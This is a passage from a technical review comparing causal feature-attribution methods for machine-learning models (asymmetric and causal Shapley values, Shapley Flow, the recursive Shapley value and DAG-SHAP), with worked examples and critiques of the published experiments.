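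The mobile network data are the closest to a real root-cause problem. The ten groups, from the available radio spectrum to the quality of the channel, predict download speed, and experts supplied the causal graph. The unrestricted model lowers the variance from 93.35 to 41.28, and complex interactions account for only 2.80 of that reduction. Most ASV scores are nearly the same in the additive and unrestricted models. Spectrum gets 14.10 in both, and cell load gets 15.08 in the additive model and 15.38 in the unrestricted one. The score for dimensioning nearly doubles but remains small, rising from 0.84 to 1.59. Channel quality, which is far downstream, falls from 5.26 to 4.99, so the interaction credit does not accumulate at the end of the causal chain.

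Kelen and colleagues take the modest differences as a sign that the causal order is correct and that there are no confounders. That seems too strong. The figure of 2.80 comes from comparing two full models, so it would be the same in any order, including a wrong one. It shows that the groups interact little, which makes the scores less vulnerable to this problem, but it is not evidence about the direction of the causal arrows.

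### Which objections reach causal Shapley values

The exclusive-or, squared and product cases all require features whose effects are not additive. They also require asymmetry, so they apply to asymmetric causal values as much as to ASV. Symmetric causal values split the credit equally when the features are independent. This equal split is only a convention, but it does not depend on a causal arrow that might be wrong.

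The cancelling-noise case also arises in a linear model, and causal Shapley values don't handle it well either. Suppose A and B both equal 1, so that X₁ is 1.1, X₂ is −0.9 and the prediction is 1. With X₁ ordered first, ASV gives the features 0.11 and 0.89. Causal values give them 2.8 and −1.8 if the user declares that X₁ causes X₂, and 5.5 and −4.5 if the user declares a hidden common cause (calculated for this report). These causal scores are much larger than the prediction and have opposite signs because setting one feature alone breaks the relationship that cancels the noise. ASV therefore makes X₁ look unimportant, while causal values make an ordinary prediction look like the result of two strong, opposing influences.

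Jullum and colleagues note that asymmetric Shapley values (ASV) and causal Shapley values both rely on the user's causal order, so a wrong arrow in the causal graph can distort either. The resulting error in causal values shrinks to zero as the dependence between the features disappears, but the error in ASV may not.

In their supplement, Heskes and colleagues apply both methods to real dementia data in which the dependencies are weak. A small network distinguished healthy people from patients with mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's disease, using seven features, including the number of APOE4 gene variants and the level of amyloid beta, a protein that the gene affects. Symmetric causal scores were close to marginal ones. Asymmetric scores put more weight on the gene, because they give it all the credit for its effect through amyloid beta. Asymmetry moved credit towards the root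 here, presumably because the two features overlap more than they interact.

### When the order is a fact about time

Asymmetric scores make more sense when the features have a clear order in time, an exception that Heskes and colleagues allow. Suppose two players reveal coins one after the other, and the first player wins if the coins differ. The first coin leaves the odds unchanged, and the second determines the winner. A score that gives all the credit to the second coin accurately describes how the odds changed. Frye and colleagues used ASV in this way for the EEG readings.

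The same score is a poor measure of responsibility, since the first player could also have changed the result by choosing the other side. It also fits badly with Spellman's work on crediting the first cause, since ASV assigns the first event no credit in this game.

Van de Wiel and colleagues have a different reason to prefer asymmetric values. In their cancer study, they are confident that genes come before the disease state, but they don't know how either relates to age or gender. Causal Shapley values would require them to say whether those correlations come from a hidden cause or from mutual influence, and they think clinical researchers often lack this information. There is also little sign in their data that the genes lose credit under ASV. The genes gained credit in all three models they trained, including a fully linear one in which genes and disease state cannot interact. The overlap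 between genes and disease state seems to matter more than any interaction.

Frye and colleagues say that users of ASV should include causal information only after an expert in the subject has verified it. They argue that this responsibility comes with the method's flexibility and is not a flaw. The condition is a fair answer to the zero-strength link, because a careful expert would not declare one. It does not help when the link is real but weak. An expert could correctly confirm that X₁ slightly influences X₂, and ASV would still give X₁ no credit in the exclusive-or model.

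## Survival prediction from health data: credit on edges instead of nodes

Wang and colleagues developed Shapley Flow, which scores the edges of a causal graph instead of its nodes, because node scores that sum to the prediction cannot fully show the effects at both ends of a causal chain. Each edge's score is the amount of the prediction that travels along it. They tried the method on a model that predicts survival from a health survey.

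### A message along each edge

Shapley Flow divides credit for the difference in a model's output between two inputs, f(x) − f(x′). The foreground sample x is the case of interest, and the background sample x′ is the case to compare it with, such as a typical patient. Averaging the scores over many background samples compares x with the whole population.

Each edge passes one variable's current value to another. All variables start at their background values. Until an edge passes on a new value, the variable it points to keeps using the old one, even if the source variable has already changed.

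Closing one edge at a time would not measure its importance reliably. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least one of two inputs is 1, and both inputs change from 0 to 1. Closing either edge alone leaves the output at 1, so both would score zero. Shapley Flow instead averages over the orders in which the messages could arrive, using a procedure called depth-first search:

1. Add a start node with an edge to each root cause, and choose a random order for the edges out of each node.
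2. Follow the first edge from the start node and update the variable at its end.
3. Continue along that variable's first outgoing edge, and so on down to the output. Credit any change in the output to every edge on the path.
4. Go back to the last node that still has an unused edge and follow that edge down to the output. Repeat until no paths remain, at which point all variables have their foreground values.
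5. Average the results over all the possible orders, or over a random sample of them.

If Π is the set of these orders and Δ is the change in the output when the search completes path p, the score of edge e is

$$\phi(e)=\sum_{p\,\text{ contains }e}\ \frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\Delta_{\pi}(p).$$

Suppose a switch turns on a heating system's pump and burner, and someone opens the gas valve separately. A model takes the states of the pump, burner and valve as inputs, and outputs 1 if all three are on and 0 otherwise. Everything is off in the background and on in the foreground, so there is 1 unit of credit to divide.

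If the switch comes first, the pump and burner turn on without changing the output. The valve then changes it to 1, and the two edges on the valve's path each get the whole unit of credit. If the valve comes first, the output changes to 1 when the second of the pump and burner turns on, and every edge on that component's path gets the whole unit, including the edge into the switch. On average, the edge into the switch and both valve edges carry 1/2 each, and the edges into and out of the pump and burner carry 1/4 each.

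### Where the model begins

An explanation boundary divides the graph into two parts, with the root causes in the first and the output in the second. The second part counts as the model, and the edges that cross the boundary are its inputs. We could treat the heating model as a function of the pump, burner and valve, or include the pump and burner in the model and treat it as a function of the switch and valve.

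The edge from the valve to the output crosses both boundaries. Wang and colleagues require it to have the same score for both boundaries, a condition they call boundary consistency. Without this condition, describing the inside of a model in more detail could change the credit of variables further upstream, even though the model had not changed.

The depth-first order ensures this consistency. If the pump, burner and valve could change in any order, the valve would come last a third of the time and score 1/3, but with only the switch and valve as inputs, the valve would score 1/2. Depth-first search removes this conflict because the switch's message reaches the output through both the pump and the burner either before or after the valve changes.

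Wang and colleagues prove that Shapley Flow is the only method that satisfies boundary consistency and edge versions of efficiency, linearity and the null-player condition. The edge version of efficiency applies at every boundary, so the credits on the edges that cross any one boundary sum to the full difference in output. The credit flowing into a variable therefore equals the credit flowing out.

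Marginal Shapley values and ASV can be seen as using different boundaries in the same graph. Marginal values put the boundary just before the model and treat its inputs as unconnected, which is why the season gets no credit in the garden example. ASV puts the boundary just after the root causes. Crediting the season describes a larger model that includes the sprinkler and the pavement, not the original slipperiness model. Conditional Shapley values also fit this scheme if we add an artificial layer to the graph, in which each known feature can change the filled-in values of all the others.

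This is a helpful way to understand the argument over being true to the model or true to the data, because each side is explaining a different model. But we cannot always read both older methods off one set of edge scores, as the heating example shows (worked here):

| Method | Switch | Pump | Burner | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Causal | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 7/12 |
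| ASV, all orderings the graph allows | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Shapley Flow, edges out of each node | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Marginal values treat the three inputs as separate, while Shapley Flow keeps the pump and burner together because one switch controls both. Wang and colleagues claim an exact match between the two methods only for a flat graph, where no input causes another.

They also say that the root causes get the same scores as in ASV. This is true if ASV puts all the roots first, as Frye and colleagues did with the census data. If ASV uses every ordering that the graph allows, the switch comes before the valve in three quarters of them, because the switch must also come before the pump and burner. The valve then gets the credit for the interaction more often than the switch does. These differences disappear when the model and the causal links are linear.

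### Chains and noise nodes

Wang and colleagues ran Shapley Flow on their chain of four identical copies, where the model uses only the last. Each of the four edges, including the one into the model, carries the full difference between the two samples, so the first copy's total effect and the last copy's direct effect both appear in full. Unlike causal Shapley values, the edge scores do not shrink as the chain gets longer.

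Most variables depend on more than their listed causes. In the bike example, the day is 3 units warmer than average, and the season accounts for 1 of them. Shapley Flow attributes the other 2 to a noise node, an added source that represents whatever the listed causes of temperature don't determine. With an average day as background, the edge from season to temperature gets a credit of 2, the edge from the noise node gets 4, and the edge from temperature to the output gets all 6.

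If we insert sunlight between season and temperature, season still sends out 2 and temperature still sends out 6. Sunlight sends 4 to temperature, of which 2 came from season and 2 from sunlight's own noise node. Season and temperature therefore keep their totals when the user adds detail to the path between them. No node-based method in the earlier comparison kept both totals.

The noise edges measure what each variable adds to what it inherited. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* illustrates this with three trains, where a delay to the first delays the second, which delays the third. If the second train inherits ten minutes of delay and adds two more, its intrinsic contribution is two minutes. Its total influence is larger, because arriving on time would have removed all twelve. Shapley Flow can show the intrinsic contribution on the edge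 from the train's noise node and the total influence on the edges out of the train. Sun and colleagues object that flow methods give only root variables a contribution of their own, which is fair for a graph without noise nodes.

### Two people in a nutrition survey

The main study uses data from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, with 18 demographic and laboratory measurements for 9,932 people. Wang and colleagues trained an XGBoost model of 100 trees to predict survival. The model outputs a log hazard ratio, so a positive score means a higher predicted risk of death.

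The researchers drew the causal graph themselves. Age, race and sex are the root causes. They affect the poverty index, and all four affect the health measurements. The graph also has arrows for arithmetic relationships. For example, pulse pressure is the difference between systolic and diastolic blood pressure. To group related measurements, the researchers added four variables that are not in the survey: blood pressure, blood protein, iron and inflammation. They then fitted an XGBoost model to predict each variable from its causes and gave each variable a noise node.

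The first example compares a person aged 40 with a background person aged 35. Serum protein is 6.5 for the first and 7.6 for the second. The researchers sampled 10,000 orderings for each method and obtained these scores, among others:

| Feature | Marginal | Conditional | ASV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.10 | −0.26 | 0.16 |
| Serum magnesium | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Serum protein | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0 |
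| Blood protein (added) | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Systolic pressure | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Diastolic pressure | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0 |
| Blood pressure (added) | 0 | 0 | −0.14 |

Conditional values make being five years older appear protective, although age and early death are positively correlated in the data. Wang and colleagues attribute this sign to orderings in which magnesium comes before age. The person's magnesium level suggests someone older than 40, so learning the true age lowers the expected age and the predicted risk. When they averaged over 100 background people for another case, the conditional score for age again had the opposite sign to the other methods' scores.

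Age's higher ASV score is consistent with an extra effect through blood pressure, which Shapley Flow shows as a separate route. We can estimate the size of this effect from the table if we treat the marginal scores as the direct flows. The two pressure readings send about −0.09 to the output, but the noise node for blood pressure supplies −0.14. Because flow in equals flow out, something else must supply about +0.05. If that is age, its direct 0.10 and indirect 0.05 add up to 0.15, close to its ASV score of 0.16. This person's blood pressure would then have lowered the predicted risk even more if they had not been five years older than the background person.

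The zero for serum protein is less persuasive as a criticism of ASV. Wang and colleagues say that a reader of the ASV scores would miss the effect of changing serum protein, because blood protein, its cause in the graph, gets all the credit. But blood protein is one of the grouping variables they added. Without it, serum protein would have its own noise node directly upstream and would presumably get most of the −0.08. The example shows how sensitive ASV is to an extra upstream variable, but not that ASV leaves out protein's effect.

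A second person is a better example, because no grouping variable is involved. This person is 42 and white, and the background person is 35 and Black. Switching from marginal values to ASV changes race's score from −0.06 to −0.24 and magnesium's from −0.21 to −0.15. In the survey, changing race from Black to white raises average magnesium by 0.07 units, about a quarter of the 0.26-unit difference between the two people. Magnesium's score shrinks by a similar fraction. Shapley Flow shows this as a flow from race to magnesium, along with others through blood pressure and blood protein.

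These routes depend on the assumed graph. Wang and colleagues call it an oversimplification and say the relationship between race and health measurements is far more complex. A reader should therefore not conclude that they measured how race affects magnesium or survival.

No public ASV program existed, so the researchers filled the ASV column with the credit on the edges out of the root causes and noise nodes. For linear models, this gives the same scores as ordinary ASV. With interactions, the scores can differ because Shapley Flow lets the noise nodes come in any order, while ASV puts a cause before its effect. In the exclusive-or example with a zero-strength link, the noise nodes would get −1/4 each instead of ASV's 0 and −1/2 (calculated for this report, averaging over backgrounds). The survival model can contain interactions, so its ASV scores might have been somewhat different with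 another program.

Edge scores are also useful when a variable's effects cancel out. For one person in the census data, age seems unimportant under marginal values, conditional values and ASV, but Shapley Flow shows effects of opposite signs along different edges. This matters to someone who expects one of those links to change, since the remaining effect could be large.

### A test with linear models

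In a linear model, we can calculate direct and total effects exactly and compare the scores with them. Wang and colleagues did this for the survey and for a random graph of ten nodes, in which each possible arrow had a 50% chance of appearing. The table gives the mean absolute error over 1,000 test cases and all the nodes.

| Method | Direct, survey | Direct, random graph | Total, survey | Total, random graph |
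|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Conditional | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| ASV | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last two columns are labeled "indirect", but the correct answer for them is defined as the change in output after an intervention sets the feature to its new value. That change is the total effect, because it includes any direct effect.

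Shapley Flow was almost certain to pass this test because, in a linear system, the edge from a feature to the model carries exactly the feature's direct effect, and the edges out of the feature sum to its total effect. The zeros confirm that the program works, but they are not evidence that edge scores explain predictions better. ASV gets the total effect right for root causes, and its errors come from the variables further downstream.

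The test also leaves out causal Shapley values, which Wang and colleagues describe as concurrent work. The bike example suggests that causal values would have matched neither the direct nor the total effects. The direct effects of season and temperature are 0 and 6, and the total effects are 2 and 6. The causal values are 1 and 5, so their mean error is 1 in both comparisons. ASV has a mean error of 2 for direct effects and 1 for total effects, and marginal values have mean errors of 0 and 1 (calculated here).

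### The recursive Shapley value

Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021), in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*, developed a similar method called the recursive Shapley value. Their example has two root causes, X₁ and X₂, and three variables that depend on them:

$$X_3=5X_1,\quad X_4=X_2,\quad X_5=X_2,\quad Y=X_1+X_3+2X_4+2X_5.$$

When both roots change from 0 to 1, Y changes from 0 to 10. The method gives all 10 units to a start node, then treats that node's outgoing edges as the players in a Shapley calculation. The edge to X₁ gets 6 and the edge to X₂ gets 4. The method then divides X₁'s 6 units between its edge to X₃ and its direct edge to Y. If the edge to X₃ stayed closed, X₁ would receive only 1 unit, so that edge gets 5 and the direct edge gets 1. In the same way, X₂ sends 2 units to X₄ and 2 to X₅. X₃, X₄ and X₅ pass on what they receive.

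Singal and colleagues show that only this method meets four conditions: flow in equals flow out at every node, redundant edges carry nothing, equivalent edges out of a node carry the same amount, and the scores are linear. Both papers can claim a unique solution because they start from different conditions. Shapley Flow has no separate symmetry condition because its choice of orderings already determines how it treats edges.

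For linear systems, Shapley Flow and the recursive Shapley value both give the flows obtained by multiplying the coefficients along each path. They also agree on some interactions. *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models* (Singal and Michailidis, 2024) considers Y = X₁X₂, where X₂ copies X₁ and both change from 0 to 1. The natural direct and indirect effects are both 0, although Y changes by 1. Shapley Flow and the recursive Shapley value both assign 1/2 to each route.

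The two methods can differ when messages reach a variable by more than one route. Let C = A + B, D = E = C, and Y = D²E. If A and B both change from 0 to 1, C changes from 0 to 2 and Y changes from 0 to 8.

Shapley Flow visits C twice, once for each root. After the first visit, C, D, E and Y are all 1. Whichever of D and E changed second gets credit for Y's increase of 1, so each gets half on average. On the second visit, C becomes 2. If D changes first, Y goes from 1 to 4 and then to 8, adding 3 for D and 4 for E. If E changes first, Y goes from 1 to 2 and then to 8, adding 1 for E and 6 for D. Summing the average credit from each visit gives 5 for the route through D and 3 for the route through E.

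The recursive Shapley value is calculated by comparing Y when different edges out of C are open. If only one is open, either D or E stays at 0, and so does Y. If both are open, Y reaches 8. The two edges are therefore equivalent, and each gets a credit of 4 (both results were calculated for this report).

Neither answer seems clearly wrong. If A and B change one after the other, C passes through 1, and Shapley Flow averages over what happens next. If they change together, C goes straight from 0 to 2, so there is little reason to credit D for an intermediate state that never occurs.

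If two graphs produce the same output from the same root causes, each method gives those causes the same credit in both graphs. Singal and Michailidis use a well-known puzzle as an example. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Each thrower gets 1/2, even if the graph includes the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. They count this as an advantage, because another responsibility score gives Billy 1/2 or 0 depending on how detailed the graph is. But many people would say Suzy broke the bottle, and crediting edges does not by itself capture that judgement. Modelling the throws as two changes in sequence gives Suzy all the credit.

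Singal and Michailidis also propose using the flows to measure discrimination. A user decides which edges are unfair, such as a direct edge from sex to income, and checks how much of the effect flows along them. This would avoid a problem with the college admissions test. If a college ignores department and favours men, the edge from department to admission gets no credit, so credit due to gender is not assigned to department.

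### What edge scores cost

Unlike ASV and causal Shapley values, Shapley Flow needs every arrow in the graph, and Wang and colleagues leave partly known graphs to future work. They argue that older methods also make causal assumptions, but less openly. They are right, but a rough causal order is much easier to defend than a full graph of 18 health measurements.

The user also needs a mechanism for each variable, which is a rule that computes its value from its causes and its noise. For a continuous variable, Wang and colleagues take the noise to be the difference between the fitted prediction and the observed value. For a variable that can only be 0 or 1, they treat the noise as a random number between 0 and 1. If the fitted model gives 0 a probability of 0.3, the variable is 0 when that number falls below 0.3. When the observed value is 0, they therefore draw many numbers below 0.3 and average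 the resulting scores.

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* points out that this choice of mechanism matters because data and a causal graph don't determine it. Suppose X and Y look like two unrelated fair coins, X comes before Y, and the model uses only Y. Y could be its own coin toss, or it could equal a hidden coin when X is 0 and the opposite of that coin when X is 1. The data look the same in both cases.

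If X and Y are both 0 in the background sample and 1 in the foreground sample, the first mechanism gives all the credit to Y's noise, which changed. The second gives it all to X, because the hidden coin is 0 in both samples. Averaging over background samples reduces the gap, but X still gets half the credit under the second mechanism and none under the first. Causal Shapley values give X zero under both mechanisms, because they depend only on the distribution of Y after someone sets X (calculated for this report). Edge scores therefore rely on an assumption about the mechanism that causal Shapley values don't need.

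The recursive Shapley value can also be slow to compute. For linear systems, the time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph, but in general the time for an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of edges, so Singal and Michailidis use random samples. For one edge in a graph with three layers of seven variables, 900 samples took 90 seconds. With five layers, 900 samples took about seven hours. The two also suggest further sampling methods that would reduce this time.

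Crediting edges can leave the reader with many values to interpret. Twelve features can have up to 78 edges among themselves and to the output, not counting edges from noise nodes. Wang and colleagues show only the ten largest in their figures to keep them readable. The flows shown therefore no longer have to balance at each node, and many small omitted edges could together matter more than one that is shown.

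Giving each variable one total simplifies the graph but can count the same credit more than once. Wang and colleagues add up the credit on the edges out of a node, while Singal and Michailidis add up the credit on the edges into it, which gives the same total for any variable inside the graph. In the example with five variables, the totals are 6, 4, 5, 2 and 2. They sum to 19, although the output changes by only 10, because the 5 units that pass from X₁ to X₃ count towards both variables, and X₂'s 4 units count again at X₄ and X₅.

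Each total correctly measures how much of the change passes through that variable, but the totals are not shares. Only the credits on edges across a single boundary sum to 10. Dividing the totals by 19 to get percentages would also make scores shrink, as they do with causal Shapley values. X₁ would have 32% of the importance. If we inserted an exact copy of X₂ on the way to X₄, the totals would sum to 21 and X₁ would fall to 29%, even though the effect of X₁ on the output had not changed.

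## Two linked features in DAG-SHAP: edge interventions with one score per feature

Sun and colleagues propose DAG-SHAP, which assigns credit to the edges of a directed acyclic graph (DAG) but still gives each feature one score. Because it credits each change in the output to a single edge, adding up the credit on a feature's outgoing edges counts nothing twice, and the feature scores sum to the prediction minus the baseline.

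### Setting one edge at a time

In the running example, feature X₁ affects the output Y both directly and through a second feature, X₂. X₁ does not determine all of X₂. The graph's three edges are X₁→X₂, X₁→Y and X₂→Y.

An edge intervention fixes the value that a feature sends along one edge and leaves its other edges unchanged. If we set X₁→X₂ to 1, X₂ behaves as if X₁ were 1, but the model still receives a randomly drawn X₁ as its direct input. Setting X₁ itself to 1 would change both X₂ and the direct input.

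The edges into a feature must be set before the edges out of it. X₁→X₂ therefore comes before X₂→Y, while X₁→Y can come at any point, which leaves three orderings out of six. The score of an edge is its average contribution over the permitted orderings Π, and the score of a feature is the sum over its outgoing edges:

$$\Psi(e)=\frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\bigl[v(B_e^{\pi}\cup\{e\})-v(B_e^{\pi})\bigr],\qquad \Phi(k)=\sum_{e\text{ out of }k}\Psi(e).$$

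Here B is the set of edges that come before e, and v is the expected output once those edges carry their actual values.

When X₁→X₂ is set, X₂ has no fixed value yet, so the program draws it from its distribution given X₁ and passes it to the model. X₁ gets credit for the resulting change. When X₂→Y is set later, X₂ gets credit only for the difference between its actual value and what we expected given X₁. Shapley Flow would credit the first change to both edges on the path.

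### Two worked examples

In one example from Sun and colleagues, X₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, X₂ is X₁ plus a second, independent number of the same kind, and the model outputs the larger of the two features. The case to explain has X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2. The model's average output is 1 and its prediction is 2, so there is 1 unit to divide (worked here):

| Ordering | X₁→X₂ | X₁→Y | X₂→Y |
|---|---|---|---|
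| X₁→X₂, X₁→Y, X₂→Y | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| X₁→X₂, X₂→Y, X₁→Y | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| X₁→Y, X₁→X₂, X₂→Y | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The direct edge matters only when it comes first, because it then guarantees an output of at least 1. Each feature scores 1/2. ASV gives the same result, while causal Shapley values give X₁ 1/4 and X₂ 3/4.

Sun and colleagues report 3/2 for X₁ and 1/2 for X₂, and conclude that DAG-SHAP correctly ranks X₁ first. The extra unit appears because they start from an output of 0, although they define the baseline as the model's average output, which is 1 here. With that baseline the two features tie. (They also print 5/4 for an expected output that should be 7/6, but this only moves credit between the two edges of X₁.)

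In their second example, DAG-SHAP and ASV do give different scores. X₂ is now X₁ times an independent uniform number, the model outputs X₁ times X₂, and both features equal 1. With the average output of 1/6 as the baseline, DAG-SHAP gives 5/12 to each feature, while ASV gives 1/3 to X₁ and 1/2 to X₂. Sun and colleagues again use a baseline of 0, and get 2/3 for X₁ and 1/3 for X₂ with DAG-SHAP, and 1/2 for each with ASV.

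For this graph, the relation between the two methods is simple (worked here):

$$\phi_1^{\text{DAG-SHAP}}=\phi_1^{\text{ASV}}+\tfrac13\Bigl\{\bigl[f(x_1,x_2)-\mathbb{E}f(X_1',x_2)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_1,X_2')-f(X_1',X_2')\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

X₁′ is a random draw of X₁, and X₂′ is an independent draw of X₂ given the actual x₁. The expression in braces is an interaction that measures how much more the direct input of X₁ matters once X₂ has its actual value. ASV gives all of this interaction to X₂, whereas DAG-SHAP gives X₁ a third of it because X₁→Y comes after X₂→Y in one of the three orderings.

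If the model adds up separate terms for the two features, the interaction is zero and DAG-SHAP equals ASV. In the bike example, DAG-SHAP gives the season 2 and the temperature 4. When the model also uses the season directly, both methods give each feature 4. The two methods also agree on linear graphs of any size, where each feature's score is its own part multiplied by its total effect.

### The four properties

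Sun and colleagues judge attribution methods by efficiency and three other properties:

- Causality: a score depends on what interventions do to the output, not on correlations in the data.
- Externality: a feature is also scored together with its descendants, so it can share in what they achieve jointly.
- Exogeneity: a feature gets credit only for its own part, not for what it inherited from its causes.

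Their comparison is as follows:

| Method | Causality | Efficiency | Externality | Exogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, conditional, causal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ASV, asymmetric causal | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shapley Flow | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Recursive Shapley value | Yes | No | No | No |
| DAG-SHAP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They claim that DAG-SHAP is the only method with all four properties. Their appendix argues that DAG-SHAP has each property, but not that no other method could. Changing the weights on the orderings gives another method with all four. For example, if the ordering that puts X₁→Y last gets a weight of 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each, X₁ receives half the interaction instead of a third, and the four definitions allow this.

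DAG-SHAP also provides less externality than the table suggests. Suppose a shop's sales equal its visitors times the share of them who buy, and a model uses only the sales figure. Visitors and the buying share, measured as fractions of their maximum, each vary uniformly between 0 and 1, and both are 1 today. Average sales are 1/4, and expected sales are 1/2 when visitors are at their maximum. DAG-SHAP therefore gives visitors 1/4 and sales 1/2, although visitors and the buying share play identical roles. Visitors have no direct edge to the output, so only one ordering is possible and DAG-SHAP matches ASV.

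Sun and colleagues would probably not count this as a failure, since they say externality problems disappear when each feature has only one outgoing edge. Externality would then cover only interactions between edges that could come in either order.

Because the sharing is partial, DAG-SHAP also keeps some of ASV's sensitivity to weak arrows. In the exclusive-or example, adding a zero-strength arrow from X₁ to X₂ changes the ASV scores from −1/4 each to 0 and −1/2. With the same arrow, DAG-SHAP gives −1/6 and −1/3, a change one third as large.

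A longer chain can still lower a DAG-SHAP score. If we insert an exact copy of X₁ between X₁ and X₂ in the product example, X₁→Y comes last in only a quarter of the orderings. The score of X₁ falls from 0.417 to 0.396, and X₂ gains the difference (calculated for this report). The causal Shapley value of X₁ falls slightly less, from 0.417 to 0.403. In an additive model, the copy can still lower the causal Shapley value of X₁ but doesn't lower its DAG-SHAP score.

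### Do causal Shapley values reverse cause and effect?

Conditional Shapley values credit X₂ for the information it carries about its own cause, X₁, which Sun and colleagues call causal reversal. Causal Shapley values don't have this problem, contrary to what Sun and colleagues say, because intervening on X₂ doesn't change the distribution of X₁.

Their argument is about coherence. In the running example, X₁ is 0.2 and X₂ is 0.8. They object that X₂ may be 0.8 only because X₁ was 0.2, so setting X₂ to 0.8 without also fixing X₁ is artificial. The worry is reasonable, because if X₂ is X₁ plus a number between 0 and 1, it can never be smaller than X₁, yet a fifth of the random draws of X₁ would be above 0.8.

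DAG-SHAP evaluates the model on the same impossible pairs of X₁ and X₂ as causal Shapley values do. When the edges X₁→X₂ and X₂→Y are set but X₁→Y is not, the model receives X₂ = 0.8 with a random X₁. The expected output is the same one that causal Shapley values use after setting X₂ alone. DAG-SHAP cannot drop this step, because it belongs to the only ordering in which X₁ can receive part of the credit for the interaction.

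The criticism holds only for inheritance. In the example with the larger of two features, causal Shapley values give X₂ the whole unit when it comes first, although X₁ had already made half of it likely. This violates exogeneity rather than causality, so by the definitions above, the table seems to have the two entries for causal Shapley values swapped. Marginal and conditional values, the other two methods in that row, don't satisfy exogeneity either. When two features are identical copies and the model reads only the second, marginal values give the second copy all the credit and conditional values give it half, though it has no part of its own.

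### Do flow methods miss a feature's own part?

Sun and colleagues leave Shapley Flow and the recursive Shapley value out of their experiments because, in their view, these methods credit only features with no incoming edges. But Wang and colleagues added a noise node to every feature in their survey study, and their proof that Shapley Flow is unique also treats noise nodes as part of any causal graph. With these nodes, in the example with the larger of two features, the edges out of X₁ carry 1/2 and the edge from the noise node of X₂ carries 1/2, the same as the DAG-SHAP scores.

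Adding noise nodes also resolves the complaint about efficiency. The edges out of the root causes and noise nodes all cross one boundary, so their credits sum to the prediction minus the baseline, and each feature gets one score. The two "No" entries for Shapley Flow therefore depend on leaving out the noise nodes and adding up credits for edges from different boundaries. A fair experiment would have included Shapley Flow with noise nodes.

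### Experiments with a favourable benchmark

The synthetic dataset has four features. X₁ and X₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 10. X₃ and X₄ are each X₁ + X₂ plus its own uniform random number between 0 and 10, and the target is X₁X₃ + X₂X₄. The two real datasets are the census income data, with six features, and Griliches76, a set of US labour-market data. In Griliches76, the features are IQ, education and years in the current job, and the target is the logarithm of weekly income.

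Sun and colleagues trained a neural network and an XGBoost model on each dataset. They estimated how features respond to their causes with another kind of neural network, which outputs a distribution instead of a single value. They sampled 200 orderings for each case. The table shows each method's mean absolute error against a benchmark.

| Data and model | DAG-SHAP | Causal | Marginal | Conditional | ASV |
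|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, neural network | 6.84 | 58.75 | 19.80 | 31.02 | 78.92 |
| Synthetic, XGBoost | 4.21 | 33.98 | 21.30 | 32.15 | 94.09 |
| Census, neural network | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Census, XGBoost | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 1.59 | 2.11 |
| Griliches76, neural network | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 2.44 | 1.76 |
| Griliches76, XGBoost | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

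DAG-SHAP has the lowest error in every row, but the benchmark practically guarantees this. Sun and colleagues built the benchmark by splitting a feature that has several outgoing edges into copies, one for each edge, then calculating asymmetric causal Shapley values on the new graph and adding up the copies' scores. Ordering the copies is the same as ordering the original edges, so the benchmark is DAG-SHAP calculated another way (apart from how the program draws the copies before setting them). DAG-SHAP's error therefore mainly reflects sampling and estimation. The other errors show how far each method is from DAG-SHAP, so they can't show which method gives the best explanation.

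The figures for ASV raise a separate problem. The synthetic data have simple equations, so we can calculate the scores exactly if we assume that the trained model has learned the true function. The table compares the reported errors with our own calculations of each method's average distance per feature from DAG-SHAP.

| Scores | Exact distance | Reported, neural network | Reported, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
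| ASV | 1.6 | 78.92 | 94.09 |
| Causal | about 11 | 58.75 | 33.98 |
| Marginal | about 21 | 19.80 | 21.30 |
| Zero for every feature | about 38 | – | – |

The marginal figures agree well with the calculation, which suggests that it uses the right scale. ASV should have come closest to the benchmark by a wide margin, but its reported error is at least twice the error from scoring every feature zero. Sun and colleagues also write that ASV failed to detect the influence of X₁ and X₂ on their descendants, although ASV by definition credits that influence to X₁ and X₂. The most likely explanation seems to be a mistake in the ASV program or in the distributions it used. The errors for causal Shapley values on the synthetic data also look too large.

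To check whether sampling noise explained the gaps, Sun and colleagues ran each method twice and subtracted the difference between the two runs from that method's error. DAG-SHAP still had the smallest error in all six comparisons. This check can't detect a systematic fault, because both runs would share it.

They also tested speed on a graph with 100 features and 200 edges, made from 25 copies of the synthetic graph. With 128 sampled orderings and 128 parallel threads, one case took 57.5 seconds, and two runs differed by 5.17%. With 384 orderings, the difference fell to 3.71%.

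The published algorithm could not have produced these times. It shuffles all the edges and discards any ordering that breaks the rules. About 1 shuffle in 9 is valid in the original graph, but only 1 in 9²⁵, or about 1 in 700 billion trillion, is valid in the large graph (calculated here). The timed program must build valid orderings directly, and Companeetz and colleagues found that sampling such orderings evenly is difficult for general graphs.

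### Crediting the noise terms themselves

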